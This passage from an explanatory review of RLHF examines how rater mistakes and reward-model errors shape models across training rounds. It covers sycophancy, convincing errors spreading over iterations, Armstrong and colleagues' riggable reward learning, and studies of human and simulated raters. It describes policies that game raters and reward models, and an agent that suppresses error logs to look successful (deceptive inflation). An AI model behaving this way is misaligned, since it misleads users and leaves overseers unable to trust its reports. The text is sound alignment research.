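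Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the agreeing answers' average multiplier to the correcting answers' (or zero if that is negative). In the invented example, a penalty of 0.16 would hold the share of convincingly wrong answers at 5%. But to penalise these answers, the developer has to recognise them, which the raters could not do. Shapira and colleagues expect any automatic detector of agreement to make errors too, which the policy could learn to exploit.

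Shapira and colleagues suspect, but do not test, that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it, while an independent rater may not share the belief. If so, thumbs-up data from users would produce more sycophantic models than labels from annotators who judge other people's conversations.

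## Whether repeated rounds reinforce or correct raters' mistakes: the theory

Suppose the developers in the invented example continue past the first round of training, and each round's finished policy becomes the reference policy for the next. Raters still approve 80% of correct answers, 10% of visibly wrong ones and 90% of convincingly wrong ones. The reward model still predicts these rates perfectly, and β stays at 0.1.

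The odds of a convincingly wrong answer against a correct one start at one to ten, and each round then multiplies them by e^((0.9 − 0.8)/0.1), or about 2.7.

| Rounds completed | Correct | Convincingly wrong | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 49% |
| 1 | 79% | 21% | 82% |
| 2 | 58% | 42% | 84% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| 5 | 6% | 94% | 89% |

The first round helps because it removes the visibly wrong answers. After that, training can only change the balance between correct answers and convincing errors, and raters slightly prefer the errors. By the third round, the policy is wrong more often than it was before training. Approval rises throughout, so a team choosing by approval would pick the last policy.

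If the raters never change, k rounds give the same result as a single round with a penalty of strength β/k:

$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Five rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.02. The damage therefore comes from the total amount of optimisation, which is easy to lose track of when every round applies the same penalty to a new starting point. If the developers kept the original policy as the reference, every round would have the same optimum, and correctness would stay at 79% however many rounds they ran. But a fixed reference also limits improvements that raters judge correctly.

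*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives the one-round version of this odds calculation for biases that come from a rater's state. It notes that the size of the effect in actual RLHF systems has not yet been measured.

### If the raters learn

After round two, 42% of the policy's answers are convincingly wrong. Suppose the raters then find out, perhaps because customers complain, and start approving only half of these answers. One more round divides the odds of a convincing error by about 20, and the share of correct answers rises from 58% to about 96%.

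During this recovery, approval drops from 84% to 67% as soon as the raters become stricter, then rises to 79% after the extra round. The policy is now far better than it was after round two, but its approval rate is five points lower.

To stop convincing errors from spreading, the raters only had to approve them less often than correct answers, and they still approve half of them. If the raters had become only a little stricter and approved 82% of convincing errors, the errors would have kept spreading, but more slowly.

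How fast the raters learn also matters. Suppose their approval of convincing errors starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points after each round. Correctness then dips from 79% to 69% and is back at 79% after round four. If approval falls by only two points per round, correctness drops to 33% and doesn't return to 79% until round ten, and the policy gives mostly wrong answers for several rounds in between.

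A long delay also makes correct answers rare. If the raters learned nothing for ten rounds, only about one answer in 2,200 would be correct, and about nine in 10,000 pairs of fresh answers would include a correct one. Even if the raters were excellent judges by then, they would rarely have a correct answer to prefer.

The argument for exposure is that exploitation makes convincing errors more common and so easier to find. Someone who carefully checked 100 answers would expect to find five convincing errors before training, 21 after round one and 42 after round two. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, regards exploits as bug reports for a similar reason. But the argument holds only if someone checks the answers or some consequence of the errors reaches the raters. A rater who approves a convincing wrong answer and moves on learns nothing from it, and seeing many such answers could even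 make them look normal, much as the marks drifted in Ziegler and colleagues' trial.

### A game between the policy and the reward model

The example has flawed raters and a perfect reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study the reverse case, with accurate labels and an inaccurate reward model.

They use a model from economics called a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, leads by determining which answers get labelled. The reward model, with parameters φ, follows by fitting the labels on those answers, which gives φ*(θ). The policy's objective J (its average score minus the KL penalty) therefore depends on θ in two ways, and so does its gradient:

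$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{standard}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{parameter steering}} \qquad \text{where } F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$$

The standard term describes how to score better with the current reward model. The steering term describes how the policy's answers will change the reward model once developers retrain it. Ordinary algorithms such as PPO use only the standard term.

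Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out the steering term can lead to what they call *alignment collapse*, in which the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. New labels may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. They also say that retraining reinforces the errors. It is less clear how this would happen, because an accurate label on an overrated answer should lower its score.

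Their simplest case shows how training can fail even when every label is correct. Answers are vectors, and the reward model is linear, so it scores an answer y as w·y for some vector of weights w. With a quadratic penalty on large answers in place of the KL penalty, the policy's best answer always points in the direction of w. All the new labels therefore concern answers in that one direction, and retraining can change the length of w but not its direction. The policy stays on a line determined by the reward model's random starting weights, and the better answers elsewhere are never labeled. Under the conditions of their proof, the policy settles past the best point on that line.

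### The proposed correction and its tests

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering effect to the reward. For a reward model that fits numerical ratings, the simplest version is proportional to

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x,y) \rVert^2$$

where U is the answer's true utility. The squared factor measures how strongly training on this answer would change the answer's own score. Overrated answers lose points in advance of the correction that labelling would bring, and underrated ones gain points. Since developers don't normally know U, a second version estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If an answer's score fell between them, FPO assumes that the answer is still overrated.

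In a small simulation with a known utility function, standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. But Gauthier and colleagues could also largely prevent this drift with either of two simpler changes. They could use a larger reward model, with 256 units in each of its two layers instead of 32, or keep all the old training data instead of only the latest 50 samples. Keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help.

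They then tested FPO on a language model with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 steps, the policy produced eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. Another language model compared the results on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA:

| Comparison | FPO wins | Standard wins | Ties | FPO share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true utility | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
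| FPO with estimated error | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The second row is the fairer test, because the first version of FPO could query the source of the labels about each candidate answer and standard training could not. The advantage in the second row is small (one-sided p = 0.029), and each method had one training run.

The "true utility" is also strange, because it measured how probable the answer's text was under a frozen copy of the model that the policy started from. The first version of FPO may therefore have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a stronger KL penalty would. The experiment is a reasonable check that the method runs on a language model, but it provides little evidence about human approval.

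### The same correction with mistaken labels

With human raters, the labels come from R_human, so R_human replaces U in the formula. Suppose a wrong answer has a true quality of 0, raters would score it at 0.9, and the reward model currently gives it 0.5. If the correction used true quality, the answer's score would fall in proportion to 0.5. With rater reward, the score rises in proportion to 0.4, because the reward model still scores the answer below the raters' mistaken 0.9.

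The version that compares successive reward models has the same problem. As the reward model learns that raters like invented citations, it gives answers with such citations higher scores, and the correction adds extra points because those scores rose. Once the reward model has fully learned the raters' preference, the correction is zero, but the reward model still favors invented citations. FPO would not change the hypothetical example, because the reward model there has no error for FPO to anticipate.

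A larger reward model doesn't help with mistaken labels either, and can represent the raters' mistakes more exactly. Keeping all the old data protects against reward-model error, but it can slow the correction of rater error if the raters later improve. Suppose developers in the example collect the same number of ratings before each round and pool them all. If the raters become stricter after round two, the pool still contains their earlier approvals of convincing errors. The next round then raises correctness to about 85%, compared with 96% if the developers had discarded the old ratings. Wolf and colleagues have compared ways of carrying data over between rounds, though with accurate simulated raters.

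In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) describe a reward model error that looks like rater error. They trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI", then had GPT-4.1 rank its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Optimisation raised the share of answers with the word from 19% to 100%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79% of the time, but the reward model scored the one with it higher 77% of the time. The rankings recorded which answer was better but not why, and the reward model attributed the better rankings to the word.

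When Hahm and colleagues repeated the process for five rounds, the word spread quickly at first but was much rarer by the fifth round, though the quality of the answers suffered somewhat. A plausible reason is that once most answers contain the word, it no longer correlates with quality in the new comparisons, and the rater's mild dislike of it starts to affect the training. If the rater had liked the word, later rounds would not have corrected its overuse in this way.

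### Agents that can influence what they learn

In all of these models, the policy's answers do not affect the raters' standards, but with real people they might. A fluent but wrong explanation can persuade a rater that similar explanations are right, and the policy's output then influences what future raters will reward.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to maximise while already acting. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well, so the child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if the parent says banker, but 1 for becoming a doctor if the parent says doctor.

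If the parents always agree, it makes no difference whom the child asks. The answer was settled beforehand, and asking only reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *uninfluenceable*. But if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing the parent. The process is then *riggable*, which means that the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. (There are also cases in between. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child can't favour either career, but can still affect the result by choosing which coin to toss.)

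An agent in a riggable process will even accept a penalty to get the answer that scores higher. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because that gives 9 and asking the father would give 1. Asking her is the worse choice by the standards of either career, because it loses a point and gains nothing.

The agent may also avoid asking. In a small simulation, both parents would have said doctor, but the agent gave each career equal weight until it asked. It therefore pursued the banker's money without asking and earned a nominal reward of 4.9, though its reward by the parents' standard was −0.1. Asking and obeying would have earned it less than 1.

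Armstrong and colleagues point out that a human in the loop can correct a reward function as the agent discovers exploits. They also warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If raters can learn from a policy's bad answers, those answers could make their judgement either better or worse.

Standard RLHF gives the policy little reason to plan such changes, because it treats the reward model as fixed within each round. An algorithm that fully accounted for the policy's effect on future scores would give it one if its answers could sway the raters. The approximations in FPO don't model raters, so they create no direct incentive to persuade them. But in general, adding foresight is much safer when labels come from a fixed source than when they come from people.

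As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened without the agent. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but gains nothing by doing so. A rough equivalent in RLHF would be to fix the rating criteria before training, or to use raters who have never seen the policy's answers.

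That stops the policy from shifting the standard, but it also stops the raters from learning, and it doesn't make the standard right. In the simulations, the uninfluenceable agent follows the mother's advice, which is defined as correct. But if raters trusted confident answers too readily before training began, an uninfluenceable process would preserve that mistake.

### A rater who knows the policy

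Lang and colleagues prove a result that supports the hope that repeated rounds expose raters' mistakes. If the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about what the log leaves out, the rater's beliefs about hidden events match how often those events happen. Overestimates and underestimates then cancel, so J_obs equals J and the policy looks as good on average as it is. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and use the result nowhere else, but it gives a standard to compare real raters with.

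In the CUDA example, the original rater valued a silent log at −2, because it might mean that the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. A rater who knows that the agent always tries to install CUDA with errors suppressed would recognise silence as a hidden failure and value it at −5. The apparent value of this policy then falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3, below the 3.5 for logging errors honestly, so the rater no longer favours deceptive inflation.

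The rater's knowledge has to keep up with the policy, though. Lang and colleagues do not study repeated rounds, but we can use their numbers to illustrate what could happen. Suppose training responds by switching the agent to honest logs, and the rater comes to trust it. The rater would now take an occasional silent log to mean that the agent had stopped early, which is worth 1 point. Hiding errors would then look worth 6, the average of 1 for a silent log and 11 for a successful installation, and the next round would bring it back. If the rater were always one round behind, the policy could alternate between hiding errors and logging them honestly indefinitely. Smaller policy changes between rounds would make this less likely.

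Even a rater with up-to-date knowledge of the policy can give scores that are right only on average. Raters who prefer convincing errors to correct answers must be reacting to a visible difference, such as a more confident tone. A rater who knew the policy well would recognize that this tone had become a warning sign and score the errors lower. But if an error looks exactly like a correct answer, even that rater has to give both the same score. Training then leaves their proportions unchanged, so the error persists but does not spread.

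Lang and colleagues also give a case in which no set of rater preferences would teach the agent to choose the best action. The agent has three possible actions. The best action usually produces a result that looks to the rater just like the second-best action's result, but it occasionally produces the worst action's result. If the rater prefers the look shared by the best and second-best actions, the agent learns the second-best action, which produces that look every time, and if the rater prefers the look of the worst action's result, the agent learns the worst action.

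Real raters are far from knowing the policy. Paid annotators may compare answers from several versions of it at once, as they did for Bai and colleagues, and users mostly see their own conversations. A few facts could still help raters, for instance that one in five answers from the current version is wrong and that the wrong ones tend to cite sources without quoting them. Raters can use such facts without understanding probability theory, but someone has to discover them first, and again after the next round.

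### More labels from the same raters

Collecting more ratings does not replace that work. Suppose three raters in the example judge each answer independently and the majority decides. Approval of correct answers rises from 80% to 90%, but approval of convincing errors also rises, from 90% to 97%, because voting cancels only random mistakes.

Agreement between raters is just as misleading. Two independent raters would give the same verdict on 82% of convincing errors but on only 68% of correct answers. A manager who used agreement as a sign of label quality would trust the labels on convincing errors more than those on correct answers. Overall agreement would also rise as these errors became more common from round to round.

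An outside check must use evidence that the original raters did not, such as the results of running the code, the contents of the cited sources or the judgement of an expert who has spent an afternoon on the task. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgements based on everything that happened with many cheap ones based on partial information. They also suggest letting raters question the policy about what they can't see, though developers would then need a way to find out what the model has represented about the situation and express it in terms people understand.

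A small number of careful checks can detect a problem as large as the one in the invented example. After round one, carefully checking 100 randomly chosen answers would typically find between 17 and 25 wrong. The raters would have approved about 19 of the 21 wrong answers expected in such a sample, and asking them to rate the same 100 again would reveal almost none of the errors they missed.

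## Studies of human raters: which answers they overrate, and what helps them

Every failure in the invented example depended on raters approving convincing errors slightly more often than correct answers. Researchers have looked for such preferences in real people through experiments and audits. In experiments, they change one property of an answer, such as its tone, and measure how the ratings change. In audits, they look for properties shared by the preferred answers in existing comparisons. Experiments are better at showing what causes a high rating, but audits cover the choices that developers train on.

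### Answers that take the rater's side

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and predicted the crowdworkers' choices from the results. Their predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

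The effect of any single feature on an answer's chance of being preferred was at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

Training can magnify a six-point edge. A 56% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.24 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the preferred answer's odds by about 11 at the optimum, if the answers don't differ in any other way. They usually do, and a correct answer may gain more from being true than it loses by contradicting the user. When Sharma and colleagues offered people a choice between a correction and a well-written answer that confirmed a misconception, people tended to choose the correction, but not reliably.

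In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people with more at stake than the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, who were playing the part of a user. In two of their three experiments, about 800 participants each imagined themselves in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the person posting behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the poster in every dispute used. Each participant read one reply, which either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour.

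The table gives the effect of an endorsing reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the reply that left them surer of themselves higher, even in disputes where outsiders thought they were wrong. They also trusted it more and were more willing to come back for similar advice. Many described the model that sided with them as objective or fair.

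The comparison is rather harsh, though. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. There was no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore measure a preference for endorsement over condemnation, and a tactful correction might have done much better than the critical reply.

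Participants also rated a single reply, whereas RLHF raters usually compare two. Some participants might have reconsidered if they had seen a critical reply beside the endorsing one. In the third experiment, nobody outside the conversation judged who had been right, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the endorsement may have been deserved.

Shapira and colleagues suspected that people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions. These experiments don't settle whether that is true. The quality gap was smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, but those conversations were also longer and the conflicts were less clear-cut.

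*ELEPHANT* (2025), by several of the same researchers, compares preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they did not accept the user's framing of the problem significantly more or less often. Some of raters' apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for sympathy, which is compatible with telling someone they are wrong.

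### How much of the agreement is a mistake

Most early work on preference data did not distinguish agreeing with a user who is right, which is not an error, from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction in an audit at Meta. A language model judged whether each user claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgements of whether the agreement was appropriate matched human judgements about 92% of the time on a set of 299 test items and about 93% of the time on a set of 99.

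They applied it to three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes by website visitors who saw answers from two models. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers split these choices into pairs.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
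| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (more minus less) | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |

In every dataset, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree, so something else decided the rater's choice. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Two other graders gave margins in the same direction.

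The margins look different again once they are split by the validity of the user's claim. These are four of the categories that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
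| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, raters strongly preferred agreement when the user was right, but only weakly when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred answers that challenged such users. Preferred answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, and in Community Alignment the two were almost equally likely to contain it. These results cast doubt on the claim that human raters simply like flattery and that any model trained on their choices will learn to flatter.

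Chatbot Arena's 23.4% is a serious exception. It is the largest margin in the published breakdown, and it concerns much the same situation as Cheng and colleagues' disputes, where someone is wrong about how they treated another person. Chatbot Arena's voters are also the closest of the three groups to ordinary users. The category may be small, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues included every category with more than 100 examples, but a developer training on votes like these would have reason to examine it closely.

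The effect of higher stakes also varied between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes claims, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. All of these figures are correlations. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable model may have been the better one.

If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters may rightly favor answers that agree with them, and a reward model may then learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Hahm and colleagues' reward model made a similar mistake when it learned to reward the word "AI" because it appeared in good answers. New labels could correct this, as long as raters marked down answers that wrongly agreed with the user.

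Raters' circumstances might also affect what they reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that sustained stress, for instance among workers who also review disturbing material, could lead raters to favour answers that offer quick and intense emotional validation. Raters working under the same conditions might all shift in the same direction. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from raters, and its numerical examples are only illustrative.

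### Confident answers, and answers with many claims

In the best-known experiment on tone, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and uncertainly. They collected 1,500 answers in these and other styles, which summarised news, described products or explained how to do things. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in the answers, another scored their overall quality and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers also checked 300 of the examples themselves for each type of error.

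Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers. With cautious answers, they were wrong about the direction of the effect. They thought that these contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal style, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. (These results leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers.)

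Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes the other, since good answers may also seem more assertive. The error counts are better evidence of bias because the researchers had independently checked for the same kind of errors, although they already expected a particular result.

Raters may also give little weight to the errors they do notice. In an earlier part of the study, with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it by far the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. When raters penalize a refusal more than a false statement, their feedback rewards the model for guessing.

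Crowdworkers also let one fault affect how they rated an answer's other qualities. When an answer belonged to a different question, they marked it as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. This suggests that they formed an overall impression early and then found errors to match it.

Newer evidence from research on persuasion suggests that the number of claims may matter more than an emphatic style. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint that has since been revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, both of which tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

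Elite competitive debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved participants 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI systems moved participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

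Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's persuasive advantage to the amount of information it gave, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone does not explain the advantage. A confident manner does not explain it either. The AI systems hedged less than the human persuaders but also used fewer intensifying words, and adjusting for these habits did not reduce their lead.

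Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Raters who feel well informed probably give high ratings. If so, a policy could raise its approval by adding claims without checking them.

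But the size of these persuasion effects can't be converted into a rate of rating errors, because the participants were doing a different task. They gave their opinions on policies, which have no correct answer, and nobody asked them to check what they read. They saw one side of the argument, while an RLHF rater would often see a second answer that contradicts the first. The persuaders also had instructions to persuade. And a person can be moved by an argument and still reject a faulty proof. The results do show that people reading for ordinary purposes don't reliably filter out false statements, and users read in much the same way before they give an answer a thumbs-up.

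### What makes raters more accurate

Raters who pay attention can still miss factual errors. The usual way to catch people who click at random is to include an answer that belongs to a different question. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' first study scored that answer below its partner more than 97% of the time, but similar crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found. The researchers had more expertise and a clearer idea of what to look for, and probably took longer, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. Hosking and colleagues suggest more precise instructions, examples and training, but they expect these to help only partially and did not test them.

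Warnings about the source seem to do little. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half the participants believed a person had written the reply and half believed an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI rated its quality 0.64 points lower, but an endorsing reply made them just as sure as the others that they were in the right. Changing the reply's tone from warm to mechanical did not protect participants either.

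Knowing more about an issue may help a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

The AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a human length and speed, sending messages of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that shorter answers or more time could help raters, but the experiment changed length and speed together, and it measured persuasion, not whether people spotted more errors.

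More time helps raters only if they use it to check something. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers approved dead links, which suggests that access to sources also helps only raters who check them. Users could also be asked for their rating later, once they have seen how the advice turned out. Researchers have tried this with simulated raters.

A critique written by another model can do some of the checking for the rater. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

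The imaginary bugs matter because training responds to the difference in approval between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose critiques led the raters in the invented example to reject 40% of the convincing errors they would otherwise have approved, lowering approval of these errors from 90% to 54%. If approval of correct answers stayed at 80%, one round of training at β = 0.1 would divide the odds of a convincing error against a correct answer by about 13. If imaginary bugs also made raters reject a quarter of the correct answers they would have approved, approval of correct answers would fall to 60%, and the same round would divide the odds by only 1.8. An aid that lowered approval of both kinds of answer by the same number of percentage points would leave the odds of convincing errors growing as fast as before. A trial of any such aid therefore needs to count both the errors it catches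 and the correct answers it causes raters to reject.

The choice of raters and the question they are asked may matter as much as their tools. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think Community Alignment's annotators may have been less inclined to reward misplaced agreement because the dataset drew on a broader pool of annotators and focused on differing values. That is plausible, but the dataset also contains different conversations and answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sampling annotators more broadly and rebalancing the data so that agreement doesn't dominate where correction is needed.

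Their evidence about rating criteria is firmer, though it comes from AI raters. They asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid correcting users "even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a three-billion-parameter model on scores from an AI rater that followed such rules. For each of 20 values, the trained model agreed inappropriately more often than one trained under rules that favoured the opposite value. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they expected them to cause problems, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, a developer who asks human annotators to reward supportive answers might want to tell them what to do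 when the user is mistaken.

### Whether training finds the errors

Training will exploit a measured rater bias only if the policy produces the kind of answer that raters overrate, the reward model learns the preference, and the bias outweighs whatever else raters reward. The false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured before and after training are a more direct test of this than anything in a preference dataset.

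The studies of raters offer limited, mixed evidence about how training on human preferences affects models. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models whose answers had similar quality scores. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

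In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models with three to eight billion parameters, after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers and after training on preferences. They used three tests, which measured whether the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions and validated users who asked for advice. On every test, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

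One model, OLMo 3, had a larger increase later. Its rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a further stage of reinforcement learning after preference training.

These results weaken the common assumption that raters are the main source of sycophancy, but raters may still amplify it. Under Shapira and colleagues' covariance condition, preference training can strengthen a habit only if the model already has it, and the models evidently acquire sycophancy during fine-tuning. The example answers used in fine-tuning may also reflect earlier human preferences, if people chose them for their appeal or copied them from models trained on ratings. All three models learned from preferences through direct methods such as DPO, rather than through repeated rounds in which people rated each new version's answers, so they had little opportunity to learn what raters would overlook.

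## Experiments with accurate simulated raters

Running many rounds of RLHF with human raters is expensive, and the results are hard to interpret. If a policy's score rises while its answers get worse, the fault may lie with the raters, the reward model or both. In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert describes some policies that game a score by producing verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and others that repeat rare words that happen to trigger a high score. The repeated words presumably exploit reward-model error, since few raters would approve of them, but the confident answers could exploit either rater error or reward-model error. Simulated raters let researchers distinguish these two kinds of error.

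### A labeller that is right by definition

These experiments usually follow *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in replacing the raters with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels pairs of the policy's answers, and a much smaller reward model learns from those labels. The gold model's score counts as true quality throughout training.

The simulated raters in these experiments make no errors. The experiments can therefore measure how well fresh labels correct a reward model, but they can't show what effect fresh labels have when raters are wrong.

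The gold score is true quality only by definition. Two of the studies discussed here use the same labeller, a seven-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm (a toolkit for simulating RLHF) that was trained on human preferences. If the people who supplied those preferences favoured confident errors, the labeller probably favours them too, and an increase in such errors would be recorded as an improvement. To study rater error, experimenters need labels that differ systematically from the true score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced such labels with simulated users.

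Random mistakes in the labels are not enough to cause rater exploitation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reversed 25% of the gold labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The better answer still won three times out of four, and the reversals didn't favour any particular kind of answer.

Coste and colleagues then trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. When they used this score to pick the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers, they saw no over-optimisation, with or without the reversed labels. With PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

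Using the lowest of the five reward models' scores is a good safeguard when the models make different mistakes about unfamiliar answers, because a policy gains little from an answer that only one model overrates. But if the labels overrate something, all five models will learn to overrate it, so the lowest score will also be too high and agreement between the models will not be reassuring.

### Four rounds of fresh labels

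Wolf and colleagues used the gold-reward-model method to study iterated RLHF. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy to answer AlpacaFarm instructions. In each of four rounds, the previous round's policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the AlpacaFarm labeller compared them, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the comparisons. They then ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a penalty coefficient β of only 0.0001, so the penalty did little to constrain the policy. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

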